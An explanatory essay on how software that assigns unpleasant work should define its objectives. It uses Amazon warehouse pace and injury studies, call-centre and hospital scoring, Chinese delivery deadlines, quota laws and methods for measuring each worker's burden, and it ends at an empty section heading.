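# What an AI should aim for when it assigns unpleasant work to people

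## Unpleasant work and the software that assigns it

Unpleasant work is work that most people would leave to somebody else if they could do so without losing pay or standing. Examples include night shifts, heavy lifting, cleaning up after others and calming furious customers. Almost every workplace has some, and somebody has to decide who does it. A foreman, head nurse or shift manager used to do this on paper, but in many firms software now does part of the job. A head nurse can share out the night shifts without stating what she is trying to achieve, but before a scheduling program can run, someone has to decide what makes one roster better than another and express it in numbers.

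### What makes work unpleasant

A job can be bad in one or more ways and good in others. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, scores jobs on seven dimensions: physical environment, social environment, working time, work intensity, skills and discretion, prospects, and earnings. Its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* is based on face-to-face interviews with 36,644 people in 35 countries. About 26% of workers in the EU said that their work puts their health or safety at risk, a share that has barely changed since 2010.

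Physical strain differs by sex and sector. In Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, which draws on the same interviews, men report more noise, vibration and heavy loads, while women report more lifting of people. A third of men and 18% of women spend at least a quarter of their working time in heat that would make them sweat even at rest, as do 68% of all agricultural workers.

Working hours are also a burden. About 17% of EU workers work at night at least once a month, meaning at least two hours between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and 21% work shifts. For 53%, the employer sets the hours and they cannot be changed. Other people can make work unpleasant too. Fifteen percent of workers deal with angry clients at least three quarters of the time, and verbal abuse is most common in public administration, where 17% report it. Most physical risks have declined, but monotonous work has become more common.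 Eurofound's *A new world of work* puts the share of workers who do it at 39% in 1995 and 48% in 2024.

Low standing is harder to measure. Sociologists, following Everett Hughes in the 1950s, use the term "dirty work" for occupations that carry a stigma. The taint may be physical (garbage, death, danger), social (servile relationships, clients whom others shun) or moral (work that people think sinful or deceptive). Other things being equal, the taint lowers an occupation's prestige, but some dirty work still has high prestige. *Contextualizing Dirty Work* gives defence attorneys as an example. Something similar can happen within a team, where a person who always has to empty the bins may mind what this implies about their standing as much as they mind the smell.

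Somebody must do most of this work. Patients, for example, need turning at three in the morning. *Dirty work and dirtier work* argues that people tend to regard the physical and social kinds of dirty work as "more necessary than evil", and the moral kind as more evil than necessary. Machines and better job design can remove some unpleasant tasks, which is better than any method of sharing them out, but others remain. Labour shortages have not made the remaining work attractive. In occupations that are short of workers, including nursing, medicine and cooking, Eurofound finds only modest wage advantages and persistently worse working time, intensity and physical conditions.

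People also differ in how bad they find the same work. Close to 70% of those who usually work more than 40 hours a week would like to work less, while 41% of those who work 20 hours or fewer would like to work more. One colleague may resent an extra Saturday of work that another would welcome. *Burden* is therefore defined as how bad a task is, in points, for the particular person who does it. Moving a task from one person to another can change the total burden as well as how it is divided.

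### Algorithmic management and how common it is

*Algorithmic management* is software that wholly or partly does a manager's tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. In *Algorithms as work designers*, Parent-Rocheleau and Parker (2021) trace the term to a 2015 study of ride-hailing, where an app matches drivers with passengers. They list six functions of such software: monitoring, goal setting (in which they include assigning tasks), performance management, scheduling, pay and dismissal. The software doesn't have to use artificial intelligence, so a simple program that assigns weekend shifts by rotating through a list of names would qualify. This matters legally because the EU's AI Act does not cover tools outside its definition of AI, as Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*.

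Estimates of how common the software is depend heavily on who is asked and what counts as using it. For Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about fifteen ways firms use software to manage workers. Four of the fifteen concern instruction: allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients to workers, and telling workers how to do a task. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one of the fifteen, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. For instruction tools alone, the figures were 69% in the four European countries and 25% in Japan. These rates are high partly because the survey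 counts a firm as an adopter even if its software only collects data about workers without processing it.

A more recent poll gives a lower figure. On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms (the size class just above medium). In the survey, 42% of firms said they use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% plan to, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 30% of the firms already using such tools use them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. If that base is right, only about one firm in eight in the whole sample uses them for this purpose (0.30 × 0.42 ≈ 0.13). Most users described their use as limited and experimental.

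Workers report even lower rates than managers. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 18% of EU employees say a computer program allocates their tasks and 10% say one determines their working hours. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), based on more than 70,000 workers, puts the share with automatically set schedules at 24%. Differences in question wording may explain part of the gap between 10% and 24%. The larger gap between managers and workers is easier to explain, because a firm counts as an adopter if it uses one tool on anybody, whereas an employee answers only for one job.

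Software probably sets the hours of between a tenth and a quarter of European workers to some degree. Automated scheduling is most common in transport, where it affects 18% of workers, and transport also has the poorest working-time quality of any sector. These figures don't show that either causes the other.

### From forecast to roster

Parent-Rocheleau and Parker distinguish predictive algorithms, which estimate what is likely to happen, from prescriptive ones, which choose an option and either recommend it or carry it out. A scheduler can use both, for example to staff next Saturday evening at a supermarket that closes at eleven.

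Scheduling starts with a forecast. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker note that some shops track customers through each zone of the floor and schedule staff according to the occupancy they expect. Based on past Saturdays, this supermarket can expect 180 customers between ten and eleven.

The next step turns the number of customers into a list of tasks, each with a place, a start time, an end time and a required skill. If one cashier can serve 45 people an hour, the shop needs four open tills, and somebody has to scrub the fish counter after closing. How the shop defines these tasks determines how many people share the unpleasant ones, and the software can't change that later. If scrubbing is a separate shift, one person does all of it, but if the shop adds fifteen minutes of scrubbing to each till shift, four people share it.

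A *constraint* is a condition every assignment must meet, however well it does on the objective. Nobody can work two tills at once, nobody on leave can work, and whoever scrubs the fish counter needs hygiene training. The shop may also require eleven hours of rest between working days. (One in five EU workers told Eurofound they had gone without that much rest at least once in the past month, so many employers either have no such rule or break it.) Suppose the shop has twelve employees and the constraints leave five who could scrub the counter.

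The objective picks among the five. An *objective* is the quantity a system tries to make as small or as large as possible, and here let it be the wage bill. Write x(i, j) = 1 if person i gets task j and 0 if not, and let c(i, j) be the cost of that match. The program then looks for the assignment that minimises

Σ c(i, j) · x(i, j)

added up over all people and all tasks, with each task going to exactly one person and every constraint satisfied. Consider the fish counter alone. If c is the wage, the lowest-paid of the five gets it. If all five earn the same, the wage bill is identical whoever does it, and the program may return the first name on the list, this Saturday and every Saturday after. Now put burden in place of wages. The same program, under the same constraints, gives the counter to whoever minds it least. Nobody has rewritten the search procedure; only the numbers in c are different.

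A computer is better than a manager with a pencil at searching through possible rosters. There are 20¹⁰⁰ ways to assign twenty people to a hundred shifts before any constraint applies, a number with 131 digits, so the software uses methods that rule out large blocks of rosters without checking each one. The resulting roster can be excellent on the stated quantity and arbitrary on everything else. For example, a manager working from habit would probably remember who scrubbed the counter last week, but the program has that information only if someone has entered it.

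Finally, the shop publishes the roster. In the Eurobarometer poll, 90% of firms said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated, so in most firms a manager approves what the software proposes. But approval is a weak check on the software's objective, because a manager looking at a finished roster of a hundred lines can catch a blunder but will not easily notice that another roster would have been easier on staff at the same cost.

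### Three people and three shifts

A much smaller case shows why the choice of objective matters. Ana, Ben and Cara work for an employer that must fill a night shift, a weekend shift and a clean-up shift. The table gives the burden of each shift for each person, and a higher number is worse.

| | Night | Weekend | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Cara | 9 | 7 | 5 |

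One person may take several shifts, and their burdens add up, so the night and weekend shifts together would give Ben a burden of 14 points. Someone with no shift has a burden of zero. A point is equally bad for Ana, Ben and Cara. These are simplifications, since a second bad shift may be worse than the first, and nobody can tell a colleague's exact burden by looking at them. With three people and three shifts, there are 27 possible assignments.

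Few employers have a table like this. Instead they have a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what matters, and the obvious one is the number of shifts each person works. Suppose Ana works the clean-up shift, Ben the night shift and Cara the weekend shift. They have worked one shift each, but the shifts are worth 4, 8 and 7 points, so Ben has twice as many points as Ana. Proxies can also change behaviour once people know about them. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker describe monitored workers who "work for data", attending to the tasks that the system measures and skimping on the rest.

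The one-each roster is also not *Pareto efficient*, meaning that another assignment would be better for someone and worse for no one. If Ana and Ben trade shifts, Ana's burden falls from 4 to 2 and Ben's from 8 to 7, while Cara's stays at 7. A program that balances shift counts could not detect this problem, because everyone has one shift before and after the trade.

Turning down a trade like that would be hard to defend, so Pareto efficiency is a reasonable requirement for any scheduler, but it leaves open who should get which shifts. Giving all three shifts to Ben is also Pareto efficient, because he carries 21 points and any relief for him would burden Ana or Cara, who had none. Giving all three to Cara or all three to Ana is efficient for the same reason. Ana minds each of these shifts less than her colleagues do, which might be a reason to give her more of them, or might just be good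 luck that has no bearing on what she owes the other two.

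## What deployed systems aim for, and the harm when workers' costs are left out

What Ana owes her colleagues becomes a practical question only once an employer measures the burden of the work, and the best-documented systems in use don't. Warehouses count items per hour, delivery platforms count minutes, hospitals count the nurses needed to cover a ward, and all of them track wages. These are reasonable aims, but none of them accounts for a sore shoulder or a skipped break, so a system can score well while the people working under it get hurt.

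The harm can come from the target or from the assignment. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara's employer wants the clean-up shift finished sooner, and hurrying makes it three points worse for whoever does it. Somebody has to clean up, so all 27 possible assignments get three points worse. By contrast, giving the night shift to Cara instead of Ana adds seven points even if the pace stays the same. Most of the evidence from warehouses is about targets, which a fairer roster would not change.

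### How Amazon sets and enforces the pace

The most detailed account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 people and obtained 285 documents from Amazon, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. The interviewees were not a random sample, because they volunteered to talk to a senator known for criticising Amazon, so their interviews are better evidence of how the system works than of how often it injures people.

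One of the three ways Amazon measures speed at workstations with a computer is the "rate", or tasks per hour. Workers in warehouses with robots reported being expected to put away up to 350 items an hour, pick up to 450, or seal up to 600 small packages with a machine. The sealing rate works out to one package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

"Takt time" is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep it at 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, and the time he spent stretching, going to the toilet or waiting for a broken machine counted towards the average. "Unknown idle time" accrues once a worker has been logged off for a total of 30 minutes without a valid reason, or when a worker is logged on but inactive. In December 2023 one employee had 48 minutes of unknown idle time and explained that they came from several trips to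 the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave the employee a written warning for the other 34.

Each week Amazon compares people who do the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee this is very rare. In 2020 the rule applied only to people working at half the expected rate or less, and the committee could not establish whether that limit still applies. Without it, somebody always risks discipline, however fast the whole group works. Junior managers are also under pressure. In several facilities they must talk to the slowest workers every shift, and they answer to their superiors when the building misses its targets, which include the cost of moving each package.

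Amazon denies that the pace is unreasonable. It says it bases expectations on what the team at a site accomplishes in a given week, adjusted for things like the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority are already doing. This does limit the target, but a pace that most people can keep up for a week may still damage their backs over three years.

### What Amazon's own studies found

In the first months of the pandemic, Amazon's injury rate fell 40% below its 2019 level. The company set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. The Senate HELP Committee obtained some of the team's documents, which describe an analysis of 42 variables for about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Two temporary policies stood out. Amazon had stopped disciplining people for slowness and had given them unlimited unpaid time off. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first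 warning about speed. For an average full-time employee, 15 more hours of flexible time lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

The team asked to keep the pause in discipline and to test more generous time off. Senior managers rejected both requests. According to the team's August 2020 paper, the managers wanted proposals that would make the work safer without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries.

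The team had started by trying to make injuries as rare as possible. It then looked for the highest pace that would keep the likelihood of injury below a threshold, which turned injury from the objective into a constraint. For pickers in robotic warehouses, the answer was 341 items an hour instead of 282, with no rise in injuries, provided that Amazon also increased unpaid time off by more than 600% and headcount by 26%. The solution also called for many more warnings, which the same paper had linked to injury. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted any of this. But the calculation shows that when an employer sets a safety constraint at the current level of injury, a higher pace can use up all the safety gained from more rest.

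One of the team's later trials changed workers' assignments but kept the same target. At a warehouse in Washington State, from April to June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons and nerves) fell by half. Picking slowed from 300 items an hour to 260 before recovering to more than 300 by the end of the trial. One site over three months is weak evidence, and Amazon has said only that it uses some form of rotation. But if the result held elsewhere, it would mean that much of the injury came from keeping the same person on one task all day.

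In 2022 Soteria proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brings a worker the next set of shelves. Amazon had Core AI, a second team of economists, engineers and scientists, check the analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. In its data, workers who averaged 250 units an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon then dropped the trial of slower robots.

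The Core AI team acknowledged a serious gap in its comparison. It could not follow individuals over time, so a picker who slowed down because her shoulder already hurt would count as a slow worker who got injured. It also had no data on how fast each person was supposed to work. Soteria's evidence has problems too. Order volumes, staffing and safety measures all changed in the spring of 2020, and one of Amazon's economists testified that the Soteria team had not controlled for confounding factors. People who received warnings may also have differed from their colleagues beforehand. The committee did not have the underlying data for either study.

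Another internal study, Project Elderwand, set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to protect the lower back. The average picker did 2,398, and at some sites people did more than 3,000. The team estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. This estimate deserves some suspicion because 1,940 picks is also 19.1% fewer than 2,398, as if risk fell in proportion to the number of picks. Elderwand also estimated that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would mean the limit reduces risk by only about 4%.

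The team proposed to enforce the limit with software that would stop giving people work until they had taken a break. Amazon ran a small preliminary trial to look for disruption to operations. The team had warned that it would be too small to test the effect on injuries. Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective, but its own witness explained in a court case that the software could not enforce the limit. So nobody has found out whether 1,940 picks a day is safer than 2,398.

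### The injury record and Amazon's answer

Amazon's injury rates are easier to establish than their cause. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US unions, analyses the figures that employers submit to the federal safety regulator, OSHA. It reports that Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2024, compared with 3.0 in other companies' warehouses. An injury counted as serious if the person missed work or had to move to lighter duties.

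How much Amazon has improved depends on the starting year and which injuries are counted. Amazon reports that between 2019 and 2023 its US rate of recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid, fell by 28%, and that injuries causing at least a day of missed work fell by 75%. The union coalition starts in 2020, when the pandemic had already pushed injuries down, and finds a drop of only about 10% by 2024.

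The coalition's figures also suggest caution about using lost days to measure safety. Across Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites, injuries that led to lost days fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers between 2020 and 2024, while injuries that led to lighter duties rose from 3.3 to 4.5, so the combined rate fell only from 5.9 to 5.7. Lighter duties may well be better for an injured person than staying at home without full pay. But a company that judges itself by lost days can report a large improvement while injuring workers at almost the same rate.

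Injuries also rise in the big sales weeks. The Strategic Organizing Center counted 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day in July 2024, about a third more than the week before. These are counts, not rates, so longer hours and extra staff explain some of the rise. Official records also leave out some of the harm. In a University of Illinois Chicago survey, 69% of Amazon warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion caused by the job, and 34% said they had done so three or more times (reported in Day 2023).

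Amazon calls the Senate investigation one-sided and Soteria unsound. Its best argument is that deliveries got faster while injuries fell, because the company sped them up by storing goods closer to customers and cutting out steps. That is a good reply to the claim that fast delivery must injure people, but it doesn't settle whether a picker handling 350 items an hour gets hurt more often than she would at 250.

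In March 2022 Washington State's labour department cited Amazon's warehouse in Kent, alleging that 10 of the 12 processes it evaluated created a serious hazard for backs, shoulders, wrists and knees, according to 3E. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw the citations out. Amazon says the judge ruled that the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and that the decision survived an appeal. The outcome should lower one's confidence in the committee's strongest claims, although a regulator's failure to prove a hazard doesn't prove that the work is safe. Pace and the fear of discipline probably cause some of Amazon's additional injuries, but how many is unknown.

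Amazon reports that recordable injuries in its US warehouses fell another 16% in 2025, while the rate of injuries that caused lost workdays stayed flat. Musculoskeletal disorders still account for more than half of its recordable injuries.

### When the score leaves out judgement

Warehouse software counts something definite, but software in call centres and hospitals is meant to score work that depends on judgement. The dispute there is mostly about what the scores leave out.

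For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres and interviewed union representatives. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents work under constant voice recording, usually with software that analyses the sentiment of each call. Some agents' scores dropped after the software was introduced, and they could not find out why. Union representatives suspect it penalises certain accents, though nobody has shown this. They also say the scores can change the variable part of pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative about the software where a manager could correct its mistakes.

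Aloisi and De Stefano report that Eurofound's 2026 study associates algorithmic monitoring of performance with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The monitoring could be causing these problems, or employers may install the most monitoring in jobs that were already stressful.

Some US hospitals use software that reads patients' electronic records and scores how much nursing each patient needs, which nurses call acuity. The hospital can use the scores to decide how many nurses a ward gets. National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, surveyed about 2,300 registered nurses in early 2024. Half said their employer used such software, and 69% of those said its scores did not match their own assessment, because the software ignored things like a patient's need for emotional support or for someone to explain the treatment. The union campaigns against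 these systems, and its survey measured disagreement with the scores, not harm to nurses or patients.

The dispute has continued. Nurses protested outside Kaiser Permanente's San Francisco hospital in April 2024, and nearly 15,000 nurses who went on strike in New York City in January 2026 included safeguards on AI among their demands. Kaiser responded to the protest by saying that its clinicians, not its AI tools, make medical decisions. This reply is more convincing about treatment than about workload. A nurse who disagrees with a score can give a frightened patient another half hour, but if the hospital has already staffed the ward according to the score, she has to take that time from her break or another patient's care. Dividing patients better among the nurses on duty would not help much either, because there would still be too few nurses.

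### How delivery deadlines tightened in China

A target can also get stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of food delivery in which couriers described shrinking deadlines. The maximum time for a three-kilometre order had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Platforms estimated delivery times from past trips. Couriers who feared a penalty for lateness rode faster, ran red lights or went the wrong way up a street, and their quicker trips then shortened the estimates used to set later deadlines.

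In July 2021 China's market regulator and six other government bodies told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" as the standard for judging couriers. The platforms were told to choose a middle value for requirements such as the number of orders and the on-time rate, and to relax delivery deadlines where appropriate.

Suppose five couriers take 24, 28, 30, 33 and 40 minutes for the same trip. The strictest standard is 24 minutes, which four of them can't meet without hurrying. The median is 30, which three already meet. But a median can also fall over time. If everyone slower than 27 minutes speeds up to 27 to leave a three-minute margin, the median becomes 27, and the next deadline is based on that. To prevent this, a platform would have to base the deadline on something other than couriers' recent times, such as the travel time at a legal speed plus the wait at the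 restaurant. Amazon bases its expectations on what a team currently achieves, which carries a similar risk, although the available evidence doesn't show that its targets have risen this way.

### Warehouse quota laws

By December 2024, four US states had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers about any quota and the penalties for missing it, according to the Senate HELP Committee. California's law, in force since 2022, also bans quotas that keep people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York passed its own law in 2022. The federal bill that Senator Markey's office (2024) describes would ban dangerous speed quotas. The committee adds that the bill would count reasonable walking time to the toilet and require OSHA to write an ergonomics standard.

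Such bans are constraints, as in the supermarket example. The employer can still aim for speed, but only among targets that leave enough time for safe work and toilet breaks. If a worker at the machine that seals 600 packages an hour can't safely do one in less than six seconds, and needs 20 minutes a shift to walk to the toilet and use it, the highest quota that meets the constraint is 5,200 packages rather than 5,400. A duty to disclose the quota doesn't change which targets are permitted, although it makes an illegal one easier to spot.

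These laws depend on what counts as a quota. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million in June 2024, and the company responded that it has no "fixed quotas". A rule that singles out the slowest 5% of workers each week has no number that an employer could write down in advance, yet it gives everyone a reason to hurry. The laws also contain no figure like Elderwand's 1,940 picks, so a pace that leaves time for toilet breaks can still be bad for workers' backs.

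New York added a Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act in 2024. *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 employees, say that little has changed and that the company has sidestepped one law and ignored the other. Its publisher, the Open Society Foundations, supports the union's campaign. On 6 October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked the New York Department of Labor to investigate, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). The department opened an investigation of JFK8 in early November.

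There is still no good evidence that the laws reduce injuries. Amazon's national figures improved in 2025, but they combine states with and without such laws. OSHA publishes injury data for individual warehouses, so a researcher could compare warehouses in the two groups of states before and after each law took effect.

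## Measuring how unpleasant a task is to each person

Before a scheduler can take burden into account, an employer needs a number for how burdensome each task is to each worker, like the nine numbers in the table for Ana, Ben and Cara. The employer can score the tasks themselves, which takes little effort and is hard to manipulate but gives every worker the same figure for a given task. It can instead ask workers or look at what they choose, which can show how Ana and Ben differ but depends on what people are able and willing to reveal.

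### Scoring the tasks

The simplest method is to count bad shifts. *A Goal Programming Model for Nurse Shift Scheduling Incorporating Flexible Constraints* (Demircioğlu and Mutlu, 2026) does this for the operating rooms of a Turkish public hospital, where the head nurse drew up rosters by hand. Over four weeks in December 2025, some nurses worked 14 days and others 26. The program's roster narrowed the range to 18 to 20 days, with at most two night shifts a week. The comparison is between a computed roster and one that people actually worked, so sick leave and swaps could undo some of the improvement. The choice of what to count also matters. Demircioğlu and Mutlu interviewed all 37 permanent nurses but none of the seven subcontracted ones, who work all the 16-hour and 24-hour duties.

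People who work the same number of shifts can still bear unequal burdens, as Ana, Ben and Cara did when they worked one each. In *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, 29% of about 570 nurses and midwives said they would rather work no nights, while a small proportion would have liked to work only nights.

An employer can instead list the features that make a task unpleasant and agree on a weight for each, as some railways do for train crews. A clean-up shift might get one point for the smell, two for the lifting and two for the late finish. Everyone can check the total, but one set of weights cannot fit people who disagree about what is unpleasant. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021), 25 shift workers ranked their tasks by how much they liked them. Of the 18 who worked as cashiers, six liked cashier work most,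 five liked it least and seven ranked it in between.

Physical strain is easier to score. The best-known method for lifting comes from NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety. Waters, Putz–Anderson and Garg (1994), in *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, start with 23 kg, the limit for a lift in ideal conditions, and reduce it with six multipliers:

recommended limit = 23 kg × H × V × D × A × F × C

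H depends on how far the hands are in front of the ankles, V on their height at the start, D on how far the load travels up or down, A on twisting, F on how often and how long the person lifts, and C on the grip. Suppose the clean-up shift involves lifting 16 kg crates from 25 cm above the floor to 100 cm, with the hands 40 cm in front of the ankles. Then H = 25/40 = 0.625, V = 1 − 0.003 × (75 − 25) = 0.85, and D = 0.82 + 4.5/75 = 0.88. If the worker lifts rarely, with a good grip and no twisting, the other three multipliers are 1, and the limit is 10.8 kg. The "lifting index" is the load divided by the limit, which is about 1.5 here. An index above 1 means the load exceeds the weight that nearly all healthy workers could lift in those conditions without a higher risk of back pain. A narrower crate that let the worker's hands be 10 cm closer to the body would lower the index to 1.1.

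ISHN's *NIOSH has your back* describes a review in which 13 studies found that the index helped predict back pain. But the index covers only two-handed lifting, not the carrying, pushing, kneeling, shovelling and working in the heat that may make up most of a clean-up shift. It also gives Ana and Cara the same score of 1.5 even if Cara has a bad shoulder.

Employers can also use scores like this to justify work they should change. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, used to publish a fatigue index for shift patterns, on which a score of 50 means a 50% chance that a worker will struggle to stay awake. According to HSE's *The development of a fatigue / risk index for shiftworkers*, the regulator withdrew the index in 2021, partly because the software was out of date and partly because some users had used it to justify work patterns that clearly needed changing. The index had no official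 safe score. Its "indicative thresholds" for railways only described what most rail companies were achieving in 2008, and the rail regulator ORR's *Benefits and limitations of fatigue risk assessment tools* warns against treating a score below them as a pass. ORR also notes that the index probably overestimates fatigue in people who always work nights.

Exposure scores are therefore more useful as constraints that rule out dangerous assignments for everyone than as measures of how much someone minds a task. An employer can't replace them by asking people what they like, because the workers in Lee and colleagues' study thought their favourite tasks were about as risky for their health as the ones they liked least.

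### Asking workers and looking at what they choose

Surveys can estimate how strongly people dislike something. In *Balancing the rota*, Dall’Ora, Barker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,449 UK nurses to make twelve choices each between two imaginary shift patterns, which differed in pay, night work, weekends off and three other features. They used the choices to estimate a weight for each feature. Working only nights had a weight of −1.113 compared with working none, and having no whole weekends off had a weight of −0.790 compared with having at least two a month.

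The team converted these weights into pay and concluded that nurses would need about 29% more to work only nights and 21% more to give up whole weekends. Both figures are probably too low, because the team valued a 10% raise at the average of two pay weights, 0.232 and 0.525, and the second is the weight for a 20% raise. At about 0.26 for each 10%, the figures become 42% and 30%. All four figures are extrapolations, because the survey offered no raise above 20%. Only 2.9% of the nurses who received the survey completed it, and the results are averages, so an employer can learn little from them about any one nurse.

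Lee and colleagues tried to learn individual preferences. Each worker first rated the importance of features such as total hours and weekday-only work, then chose between pairs of schedules, 28 pairs on average, and a program estimated new weights from the choices. The resulting models predicted a worker's choices correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models of the same workers' views about which colleague should get a shift reached 84%. The exercise helped some workers find out what they wanted. One woman at first cared most about her total hours, but after the comparisons she agreed that working only on weekdays mattered most to her and that total hours were second least important. So an employer may get different numbers depending on how it asks. Workers' preferences can also depend on their colleagues. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship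 Scheduling* (2018) describes an earlier system in which nurses bid for shifts over several rounds because each nurse's preferences changed with those of the others.

A points budget forces people to set priorities. *Accommodating Employee Preferences in Algorithmic Worker-Workplace Allocation* (Haid, Stohrer and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for logistics planners in which each person picks a preferred option for each of four job features and divides 100 points among the features. One sample employee gives 40 points to doing strategic planning, 25 to working with outside partners, 20 to travelling rarely and 15 to coordinating rather than analysing data. A job with strategic planning and little travel, but neither of the other two, scores 60. The scheduler then looks for the set of assignments with the highest total score.

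People can assign points only to the features listed on the form. In IFOW's *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools* (2024), Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher who worked on the project, gives the example of a worwho cares most about shift patterns but whose form covers only kinds of task. She also warns that a system can keep using outdated preferences. Forms also miss some of what matters. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020), a study of healthcare, found that staff often work out what is fair informally, outside the official procedure.

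Instead of asking people how unpleasant they find a task, an employer could look at their past choices, but those also depend on what other options they had. Dettling and Liberatore (2026), in *Work Schedule Preferences and Shift Schedules of Per‐Diem Nurses*, analysed a year of binding offers by 309 Swiss nurses to work single shifts. Only 11% of weekday offers included the middle shift, between early and late. The median nurse made 15 offers in the year, which suggests that most were fitting the shifts around another job. They may have left out the middle shift because they were busy then, not because they disliked it.

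### Two years of a preference-based scheduler

One hospital department has used individual ratings to schedule shifts for more than two years. Medical physicists at the University of Michigan, who help deliver radiation treatment safely, used to sign up for shifts first come, first served, so those busy in the clinic had to take what was left. Now each physicist rates every half-day as 0 (unavailable), 0.5 (available but not preferred), 1 (available) or 2 (preferred) (Rosen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A preference‐integrated optimization system for medical physics shift scheduling*).

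The program never assigns a slot marked 0. It gives each physicist a target workload, adjusted for research, teaching and leave. It then searches the rosters that meet these constraints for one with a low total penalty. The penalty for a shift rated p is log₁₀(1/p), or about −0.3 for a preferred shift, 0 for an available one and +0.3 for a non-preferred one. An early shift straight after a late one has a much larger penalty.

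From January 2024 to February 2026, the program assigned 4,980 shifts to 23 physicists. Of these, 42% were preferred, 53% available and 5% non-preferred. Rosen and colleagues add the first two figures and report that 95% of assignments matched people's preferences and availability. That is generous, since "available" only means that someone didn't object. They have no data from before the change, but a rough comparison is possible. Among the slots that physicists were willing to work, they had marked about 23% as preferred and 18% as non-preferred. A program that ignored preferences might have assigned shifts in roughly those proportions, so using the ratings probably made a real difference. The share of non-preferred shifts was 13% in the worst two months and has been less than 4% since March 2025.

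The evidence that the rosters are fair is much weaker. Rosen and colleagues did not formally measure fairness or survey satisfaction, and the favourable comments they report are informal and come from the department that built the system. The total penalty also doesn't depend on who incurs it, so a roster that gives one physicist ten preferred shifts and a second physicist ten non-preferred ones scores the same as a roster that gives both of them ten ordinary shifts. The workload targets even out effort but not unpleasantness, since a whole week on call after hours counts as a tenth of a day's work.

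### Why one person's 8 may not equal another's

Two of the Michigan physicists got more non-preferred shifts than their colleagues, and both had also labeled more shifts as non-preferred. Their ratings alone can't show whether they had more commitments to work around or were just quicker to call a shift non-preferred.

Ana's numbers have the same problem. The example assumes that a point is equally bad for everyone, but a real employer doesn't know that. Ana's 2, 3 and 4 may mean that she hardly minds these shifts, or that she reserves high numbers for much worse things. If she tripled all three, her ranking would stay the same and clean-up would still be twice as bad as nights. But the assignment with the smallest total would change from Ana doing everything, for a total of 9, to Ana doing only the night shift.

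One remedy is to scale each person's points to sum to 100. Ana's 2 out of 9 becomes 22, and Ben's 8 out of 21 becomes 38.

| Scaled points (rounded) | Night | Weekend | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 22 | 33 | 44 |
| Ben | 38 | 29 | 33 |
| Cara | 43 | 33 | 24 |

The assignment with the smallest total now gives Ana nights, Ben weekends and Cara clean-up. This looks more reasonable, but it assumes the three shifts together are equally bad for everybody. If Ana's original numbers were accurate, the true total has gone up from 9 to 13. An employer might accept the increase for the sake of fairness, but should then defend it on those grounds and not as a correction to the data.

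Scaled points also depend on which tasks are on the list. Suppose the employer adds an early delivery shift, and Cara gives it 19 points while the other two give it 0. Her original points now sum to 40 instead of 21, so her scaled score for weekends drops from 33 to 17.5. The program then moves the weekend shift from Ben to Cara because she hates the delivery shift, even though nobody's feelings about weekends have changed.

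### Exaggerating to avoid work

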